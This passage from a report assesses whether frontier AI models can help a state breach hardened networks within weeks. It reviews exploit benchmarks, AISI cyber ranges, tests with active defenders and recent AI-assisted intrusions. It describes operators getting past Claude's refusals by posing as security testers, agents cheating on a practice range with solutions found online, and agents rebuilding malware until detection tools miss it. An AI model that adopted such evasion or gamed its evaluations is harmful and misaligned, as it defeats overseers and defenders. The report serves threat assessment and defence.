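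The best counterexample is curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Epoch concludes that models did get much better at exploiting flaws, but that it's unclear whether they got better at finding them. That uncertainty may not matter much to attackers, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws and the shortage was in exploits. But a model can't supply an exploit without a serious flaw, and even the best model found none in curl, so attackers who needed to get in through curl that month would have needed another route.

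XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, tried the model before its release. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the model missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's collection of vulnerable web applications, and 55 percent fewer when both models could also read the source code. The model was better at reading code than at confirming that an attack worked.

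XBOW also tested the effect of removing either the source code or access to the running website. Losing the website hurt performance more, even though every flaw in the collection was visible in the code. Ziegler points out that in practice many weaknesses come from how a system is configured or how its parts are combined, which the code doesn't show. XBOW sells this kind of live testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the conclusion fits the munitions plant well. Attackers can study a copy of the contractor's remote-login product at leisure, but they can learn how the plant has set it up only by interacting with the plant, where someone might notice.

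Ziegler found that cheaper models, given more time, could match Mythos Preview on XBOW's tests at the same total cost. If that holds, a state without access to the best model could get much of the benefit by running a weaker one for longer.

### What hacking contests can and can't tell us

In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers plant flaws in programs and teams exploit them to retrieve hidden text. In 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude models in several such contests meant for people. The models often beat most of the human competitors, but Anthropic reported that they lagged behind the best teams on the hardest challenges.

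That result is now out of date. Mythos Preview solves nearly all of Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks from past contests, and Epoch found that several similar tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports further gains on the institute's own contest-style tasks and larger gains on simulated networks.

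Even a high score in a hacking contest is poor evidence that AI can supply exploits on demand. Entrants know that each puzzle has a solution, and the organisers usually make it solvable within a day or two. Someone attacking a real product doesn't know whether it contains a usable flaw, or when to give up looking.

### Browsers, phones and servers in late 2026

Chrome is a much better test, because Google spends heavily on protecting it and pays outsiders to report flaws. A full exploit chain takes an attacker from a web page, through the browser's sandboxes, to running code on the computer. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW built one between 2 and 7 August 2026. The chain combined three previously unknown flaws, and Google paid XBOW $250,000 for it.

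XBOW used OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to build a Chrome exploit chain in six days, at a cost of about $40,000 in model usage. It estimates that, before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, roughly 30 to 45 times as long. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the exploit ran code on Windows and that Google has fixed the three flaws it used.

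People still did important parts of the job. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and built the stages of the exploit. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the results, redirected searches, decided which pieces to join and prepared backup routes in case a stage failed. They also had practice from XBOW's first Chrome submission, which took two months. A state with skilled staff could probably match XBOW's six days after similar practice, but a novice with the same model probably couldn't.

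In October, Anthropic published five more attacks in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026). An unreleased research model had built them over the previous few months. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each attack could do and the conditions it needed.

The Chrome attack used four flaws to run code on a Mac after the user opened one web page. Anthropic also reported 62 serious Chrome flaws that Google has since fixed, including 13 that allowed an escape from a sandbox. Finding 13 makes it less likely that the result was a single lucky find. Two teams using models from different companies built full Chrome exploit chains within a few months of each other.

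The Linux attack gave complete control of a server over the network, without a login or any action by a user. Mythos Preview had failed to build this kind of attack in April. The attack works only if the server accepts connections through multipath TCP, an optional feature that lets one connection use several network routes at once. Most servers don't offer it.

The other three attacks achieved less. The Safari attack let a malicious website read data from other sites where the user was logged in, such as email, but didn't take over the device. The Windows attack could only crash a server and keep it down. The Android attack copied files from a locked phone, a Google Pixel 9 according to *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026), but the attacker needed physical possession of the phone and a USB cable.

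Anthropic says people gave the model little help beyond an initial prompt, but The Hacker News notes that the company doesn't break down what they did at each step. Anthropic also doesn't say how many other targets it tried and failed to exploit, so five successes over several months don't show whether the model can break almost anything or fails most of the time.

An attack that remotely takes over a current phone would be more alarming than any phone result so far. In November a research team called Calif posted a video of what it claimed was an exploit running on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection for people at high risk. Calif had given no technical details by 8 November, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't judge what the exploit does or whether AI helped.

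### Which software AI can exploit on demand

The table sorts types of software by how likely an attacker with a leading model and a skilled team would be to get a working exploit within days.

| Target | Best public result | On demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used software without recent patches | 8 exploits from 21 Windows patches, about $2,000 each | Yes, usually |
| Up-to-date desktop browsers | Full Chrome chains by two teams, one in six days | Probably, for a skilled team |
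| Linux or Windows, starting from an ordinary account | Nearly a dozen chains of Linux flaws | Probably |
| Up-to-date servers, over the network | Full control of FreeBSD and Linux in certain configurations | Sometimes |
| Small, heavily checked programs | One minor flaw in curl | No |
| Current phones, from a distance | None with published details | Not shown |
| Hypervisors | A flaw without a working exploit | Not shown |
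| Industrial controllers | No comparable test | Unknown |

Unpatched software is the easiest case because attackers can choose among many flaws. If each Windows patch has an 8 in 21 chance of yielding an exploit, and the chances are independent, five patches give about a 91 percent chance of at least one exploit. But hardened targets install patches promptly, so attackers would have only a short time to use the exploit.

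Against a fully patched target, attackers depend on unknown flaws and are less certain to succeed. The browser results matter most here. At the munitions plant, a Chrome exploit chain could let the attackers into the purchasing clerk's computer as soon as the clerk opened a malicious page. If that didn't give them full control, they could look for a second exploit of the kind AI already writes for Linux and Windows.

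The contractor's remote-login product is a harder case. If it is a common commercial product, the attackers can buy a copy and use AI to search it for flaws. Such products get less scrutiny than Chrome. If XBOW's six days were typical, four exploits written one after another would take 24 days, compared with 88 at the old median. But the model might find no serious flaw in some of the four products, as with curl, and the attackers wouldn't know until they had tried.

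Public evidence doesn't show whether AI can supply working exploits for the production line. Mythos Preview's analysis of unusual firmware impressed Ziegler's testers, which suggests that AI could also find flaws in industrial controllers. The attackers would first need the right firmware, and probably a controller to test the exploit on. But they might not need an exploit at all, as in Sandworm's 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

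## Can AI break into a well-secured network by itself?

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours. But no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AI agents have often done worse in tests with active defenders, although those tests used older models.

Taking over a network requires more than an exploit. At the munitions plant, an exploit might put the attackers on the purchasing clerk's computer, but they would still have to find their way from there to the production line. Researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, to test whether AI can do this. They can repeat an attack as often as they like, but most ranges leave out some of what makes real attacks slow.

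### The first ranges

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

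In such a long chain, small improvements in reliability greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt. A model that finished 30 percent of its attempts would succeed at 96.3 percent of the steps it tried, and one that finished 60 percent would succeed at 98.4 percent. Over 100 steps, the same two models would finish about 2 and 20 percent of the time. Real agents can recover from some failures, but the calculation helps explain why success on a range can rise so quickly.

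Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck on the office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges were small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network. The tests did not penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

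Failure also has milder consequences on a range than in a real network. A model that succeeds six times in ten has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. At the munitions plant, a failed first attempt might alert the security staff, which would make the second harder.

### Time horizons

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks, each of which involves finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, having timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes. Like METR's measure, the time horizon shows how much work a model can do alone, not how fast it works.

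In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling every year. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI gets a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks since late 2024, so the seven-month doubling time that Bahrami and colleagues used now looks too long.

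The models that appeared in spring 2026 were ahead of even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour ones should take almost two years. But Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and on every attempt it completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts over eight hours. Other models may already have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

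These tasks are now too easy to measure the best models properly. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text they read and write) per task, because without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. So the results can't show whether a model could reliably do a week's or a month's work. Operations inside hardened networks have taken skilled people months, so AISI needed a harder range.

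### Zero Energy

AISI deliberately left a way through The Last Ones, but not through the Zero Energy range, which also has stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the range's main defences. The corporate, management and research systems each had their own accounts and administrators. Administrators did their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer, the network signed or encrypted its internal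 traffic, and protective software on the machines looked for malicious activity.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but it had no network login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division and prove it by obtaining a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI told the models the goal but nothing about how to reach it.

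*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78 percent, the lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval based on its 12 runs.

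| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises news stories for comparing the five hours the model took to break into the range with the five months AISI had spent building it. A fair comparison would need human attackers to try the same range.

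How the models got in may matter more than how fast they did it. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this on its earlier ranges. A range with a deliberately built-in route mostly tests whether a model recognises known weaknesses, but attackers at a hardened plant would have to find a route that nobody meant to leave.

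GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though XBOW's researchers had used the same model to build their Chrome exploit chain in six days. Perhaps taking over a network requires different abilities from writing exploits, or perhaps XBOW's success depended mostly on the researchers' guidance. AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The change from no successes to all successes may exaggerate how much the models improved, because a small improvement can be enough to turn consistent failure on a range into consistent success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller gap between the models across many tests. On a suite of complete attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another suite, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges,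 compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The NCSC responded with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

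### Why Zero Energy was easier than a real target

The most important flaw, in the range's router, let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 says AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold. The strong claim requires a state to start with no access, so Zero Energy can't show that AI could do the whole job.

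It isn't clear how much the head start helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed. AISI plans to test two starting points on the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

The lack of a security team matters just as much. Software on the machines could block some attacks automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. A model could therefore spend 15 hours experimenting on the defences without anybody reacting.

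Zorz lists several other differences. The machines' software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets after intruders enter a machine, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Both differences may have made the attack easier.

Other differences could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, and it had no cloud services, old forgotten systems or real users. The models had less to search, but they also had fewer weaknesses to find and nobody to deceive, whereas attackers at the munitions plant could send the clerk a malicious link. AISI also kept the models off the internet, so they couldn't look up information that real attackers would have.

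AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a skilled operator could improve them, and a state would probably have all three. An attack partly guided by a person would still count as a yes to this report's question if AI cut the preparation to weeks.

The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses to restrict hacking by the public. The results are therefore limited evidence of what ordinary customers could do, but a government could avoid such safeguards by using its own model, getting special access from a developer or downloading an open model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new ranges with stronger security, a downloadable Chinese model matched one that Anthropic released in June 2026. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

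In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. A state without a leading AI company would then need only the model, enough computers to run it and some skilled staff.

### What happens when somebody is watching

AISI has also tested AI agents on a system with real monitoring. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to attack a test copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

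One model found a way to do this for less than £150 in usage costs. The attack chained five independent steps and relied on a configuration mistake in AISI's platform that nobody there had noticed. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI specialises in testing AI hackers, so other organisations probably have similar mistakes in their networks.

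The monitoring worked exactly as it does on the real platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. AISI doesn't say whether those alerts came early enough for a security team to stop the attack. At a well-guarded plant, though, even one such alert could start an investigation.

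Researchers at Fudan University in China built a test that puts more pressure on the attackers (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*). It had eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of which were decoys that led nowhere. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had an AI-simulated defender that reacted to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. Some machines restarted from time to time, so agents needed a way to get back in.

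GPT-5.5 was the best of the six models tested. Starting from an entry point inside the networks, it completed 31.7 percent of the tasks on average. The figure rose to 43.9 percent when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. When the researchers told it about specific weaknesses in the networks, its average was 46.3 percent. Each attempt was limited to 500 actions and two hours, so some may have failed for lack of time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than twice as long as the two-hour limit.

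The agents adapted well to antivirus software. When it deleted one of their tools, they could alter the tool and quickly regain access. But they were poor at avoiding detection. They repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake services that exist only to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs. A company has little reason to use its own honeypots, so any contact with one is a strong sign of an attack.

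Liu and colleagues also found that agents wasted effort on machines with no usable weakness, whereas experienced human attackers would have set priorities. In one network, an agent broke into the company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords, so it missed the route to the next system. The munitions plant attackers would face a similar task when they read the clerk's mail. An agent that failed to notice the contractor mentioned there couldn't go further, even if it could write exploits quickly.

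An agent is more likely to be caught the more suspicious actions it takes. If defenders noticed and acted on one suspicious action in a hundred, they would catch an agent that took 200 such actions about 87 percent of the time, and one that took only 20 about 18 percent of the time. Being slightly more careful could therefore help an agent more than working much faster.

Active defenders can also stop an attack altogether. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks with and without AI defenders. In each hour-long attack, Claude tried to capture flags, which are pieces of text hidden on the machines.

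| Network | No defender | One defender on a single machine | One defender for each machine | One defender controlling the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little because the attacker could go around it. On the small network, for example, the attacker entered through a second web server with the same kind of weakness. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attacker completely.

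But the defenders sometimes won in ways that a real company couldn't copy. On the larger network, they blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. A munitions plant can't cut off all its own computers for as long as it fears an attack. If the attackers only want to stop production, such a defence might even achieve their goal.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two exercises meant to be more realistic, from a company that supplies military and government cyber ranges. In one, Opus 4.6 took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In the other, which imitated a company network, a defender that also ran on Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines captured by 45 percent. When a smaller model defended the network, it made serious mistakes, including locking itself out, and the attacker captured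 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The defenders in these exercises started 30 minutes before the attacker, knew the layout of the network and had administrators' passwords. A real security team should have the same knowledge and access, but it seldom knows when an attack is about to begin. The smaller defending model belongs to Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers.

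Agents can also get good results by cheating. On a commercial practice network, a team of Opus 4.6 agents seemed to capture 19 of 27 flags, but had found some of the solutions on the internet. The researchers could confirm only 14. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't have found solutions this way on Zero Energy, because AISI had turned off internet access.

A newer model might do much better against defenders than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 did. Irregular's set of 22 short tasks includes evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, so there were at most two evasion tasks it never solved. But solving a short evasion task once is much easier than avoiding a security team for weeks, when one mistake could reveal the intrusion.

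### From hours on a range to weeks at the plant

The tests cover some stages of preparation much better than others.

| Stage | Closest evidence | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AI maps unfamiliar networks and finds new routes | Studying staff and suppliers from outside |
| Initial access | AI can exploit web applications, but not reliably | Getting into a hardened network from outside |
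| Persistence | Agents regain access after antivirus software deletes a tool | Staying hidden for weeks |
| Lateral movement | GPT-6.2 Astra takes over Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours | A security team that responds |
| Effect | Mythos Preview completes an undefended industrial range | Reliable physical damage to a defended plant |

Reconnaissance inside a network could probably take hours or days instead of weeks. Zero Energy required the models to understand systems they hadn't seen and find a route its designers didn't know about. A real plant has more systems and many more documents, but agents can read the documents in parallel. The Fudan agents failed to search a wiki properly, but this is a weakness in judgement that better models may not share.

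The evidence that AI can gain initial access by itself is much weaker. In the Fudan test, GPT-5.5 found and exploited only 16.1 percent of the flaws in web applications per attempt when given only each application's address. It found fewer of the flaws that were many clicks from the home page. But an attacker needs only one useful flaw, and could also use an exploit like XBOW's Chrome chain against an employee. The delay might then depend mostly on when an employee opened the malicious page.

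The best evidence that AI could shorten preparation concerns lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in. Volt Typhoon took up to nine months to cross one water utility's network, roughly 430 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The networks and goals were different, so AI wouldn't necessarily have been 430 times faster at the utility. Volt Typhoon also moved slowly on purpose, and nobody knows how much of that caution an AI attacker would need.

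The model could slow down a lot and still finish within weeks. If avoiding attention made it 20 times slower, its 15.4-hour attack would take about 13 days. If it were 100 times slower, the attack would take about nine weeks. Much of the disagreement over whether this stage would take weeks or months is therefore about how quiet the attackers have to be, which Zero Energy didn't test.

Suppose attackers spend six days building a browser exploit, wait a week for the clerk to open a page and need 13 days to move through the plant's office network. They would control the network after 26 days if the exploit works, the security staff don't remove them and the network is no harder to cross than Zero Energy. Each assumption is plausible for some targets, but no public test has examined all three together.

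Whether AI can stay in a network is harder to judge because the ranges end when the attacker reaches the goal. Staying matters more to saboteurs than to thieves, who may not need to. If AI made attacks faster to build, defenders would also have less time to discover the intruder.

Theft and sabotage differ most in what an attacker must do after taking control of a network. Administrative control of the research division would let an attacker steal much of its data, so Zero Energy comes fairly close to a complete espionage operation. Control of the munitions plant's office network wouldn't stop the production line, and Cooling Tower is too small and poorly defended to show that AI could stop it. To do that, the attackers might still need access to a separate network and physical equipment for testing. AI therefore looks much closer to stealing data from a hardened company within weeks than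 to sabotaging a hardened factory in that time.

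## What attacks carried out with AI have shown so far

No state is publicly known to have used AI to go from no access to a usable effect against a hardened target within weeks. In the best-documented attacks, AI agents did much of the hands-on work and often finished a stage in minutes or hours. But investigators rarely know when the attackers started, and the attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that good security would have removed. The largest known theft of autumn 2026, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, took months to prepare.

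### A Chinese spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

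The operators had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators pretended to be employees of security companies testing a client's defences. Each task also looked harmless by itself.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

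At those ratios, one person could supervise about 20 such jobs at once. This is the best field evidence for Neslony's idea that AI could make up for a shortage of experts. It also suggests that the human approval US Cyber Command insists on needn't take much time.

Claude's results were unreliable, though, so the operators had to check them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. It mostly used freely available hacking tools.

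Anthropic doesn't give a start date for the campaign or describe the victims' defences. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the operators may have spent months studying their targets by other means. The hours given in its examples are therefore for single stages of the campaign. There are signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

### Spies, students and criminals in 2026

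A year later, many more groups were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One involves a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. The operator's targets included more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine's government or to military drones.

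This group had AI agents check whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If any had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Tests on cyber ranges have hardly covered this kind of persistence. But rebuilding malware only gets it past software that looks for known malware. An analyst at the munitions plant might still be suspicious if the purchasing clerk's computer connected to an engineer's workstation at night.

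The same group stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied the parts and what the maker planned to release next. That is quick, and saboteurs would need to study a production line in a similar way. They would then have to make the line fail in a planned way, which is harder than understanding its design.

In another case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for flaws in the software of network appliances. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Network appliances often handle remote logins, so a similar search might find a way through the one the munitions plant's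 contractor uses.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presents the students as an example of amateurs catching up with states. That may be true of finding flaws but is less clear for intrusions. The group used AI to scout foreign governments, but according to Anthropic it concentrated its hands-on efforts on victims inside China.

Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters were the fastest, in one case going from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But the strong claim rules out starting with a stolen credential.

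None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models, which were restricted or had stronger safeguards. The cases may therefore understate what a state could do with a model like Mythos. Skill at managing AI may matter as much as the choice of model. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that orchestration has replaced technical skill as the main difference between high-risk and low-risk users.

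### Attacks with nobody in the loop

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 16 November, describes the most automated attacks so far. Two months earlier, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), Google's analysts had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. They then found one on a server its operator had left exposed, and named it exploit_agent.

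*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an AI system that compared popular web software before and after each patch to work out which flaw the patch had fixed. The system then wrote an exploit and used it automatically. A server held stolen data, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to the article, comments in the code were in Russian, but Google named no group or state.

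The attack in which AI did the largest share of the work had some of the easiest targets, websites that hadn't installed the latest patch, which are much easier to break into than a hardened plant. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim AI at patched flaws than to look for new ones, because a patch limits how much code they have to search.

Even organisations that patch promptly have little time to do it before attacks begin. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. After the flaws became public, security researchers used AI to produce working exploits within a day. By the fourth day, a campaign that probably also used AI was attacking PaperCut servers, and it eventually hit hundreds of organisations. At one, the attackers gained control of the main administrator's account within minutes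 of getting in.

Zero-days are also turning up more often in real attacks. Otto reports that Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, and 22 in August 2026. AI may explain some of the increase, but the count doesn't show who found the flaws or how, and August may have been unusual. AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most failed.

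### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

Exploit_agent is an agentic offensive framework, software that lets AI models plan and carry out an intrusion with little human input. Others began as tools for testing an organisation's own defences. ARTEX, which anyone has been able to download since July 2026, became the most prominent that autumn.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group started using ARTEX on 17 October, according to the security company CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda. In the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them and installed a backdoor.

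Human operators gave instructions at decision points, and the AI, mostly models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose the commands. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 560 times the limit AISI set for each of its short hacking tasks. Tests with such limits may therefore be a poor measure of what a determined attacker can do.

Nine break-ins in 11 days is fast, but the attackers got into less than 5 percent of the organisations they attacked. A group willing to spy on any ministry can attack all of them and collect information from those it gets into, but a state that wants to stop production at one particular plant can't make up for a low success rate by attacking other targets.

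One of the nine victims was a Greek government body. The operator gave the agents authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail server data, then another key that had apparently leaked in 2024. The agents used the keys to read mailboxes and reach the internal network. AI made quick use of the keys, but the break-in depended on somebody having obtained them years earlier, and a hardened organisation would have replaced them.

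Zorz also describes a smaller campaign that the security company Kaspersky investigated, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers, who seem to have been Chinese speakers, used a framework called CyberStrikeAI. Its timeline is unusually complete:

| Step | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | People | Not reported |
| Reconnaissance | Apparently people | About a day |
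| No activity | – | Two weeks |
| Securing access and examining the first machine | AI agent | Two minutes |
| Mapping the network | AI agent | About five hours |
| Spreading, stealing passwords and copying a database | AI agent | Under an hour |

It took three to four days to get from installing the agent to controlling the main administrator accounts, although the activity in the table adds up to only about six hours. The whole operation lasted 18 or 19 days from the break-in. Nobody has explained the two quiet weeks. The attackers may have been hiding, setting up the agent or working on other victims. Whatever the reason, a faster agent would have saved them almost no time.

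Microsoft reported even shorter times for an attack on an unnamed internet provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers were searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. They got into three more servers within 13 minutes. They ran several tasks in parallel, and when a login or connection failed, they tried another.

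Those times are measured from when the attackers could already run commands on one of the provider's servers, so they exclude the search for a way in. The compromised machines were communicating with a CyberStrikeAI console, but Microsoft couldn't tell which actions were the AI's and which were the operator's. The speed is also not extraordinary compared with that of today's fastest criminals.

### The European Commission and Swiss infrastructure

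An FBI figure covers more of the attack. The FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). These were the fastest cases, and the warning covers attacks on government agencies and dozens of critical sectors.

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission noticed an attack on its systems. The news outlet POLITICO reported that the attackers had used ARTEX. Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services were disrupted for more than ten days, at least partly because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no sign of a broad theft of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The attackers' motive and start date are not publicly known.

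A saboteur might be content with that result. If the munitions plant switches off its own computers for ten days in response to an intruder, the attackers may never need to understand the production line. But they couldn't rely on the plant to do this, and the disruption would end when the plant's managers decided it was safe to restart.

Switzerland had its first confirmed AI-assisted cyberattacks in November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that attackers using AI agents succeeded in four of five attacks. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption.

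An organisation counts as critical infrastructure because of its importance, so it isn't necessarily well protected. The Swiss authorities haven't named the operators or said whether the attackers got close to industrial equipment. An intruder could break into a water company's billing system without being able to affect the water. The authorities don't know who the attackers were, so state involvement is uncertain.

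### The Binance theft

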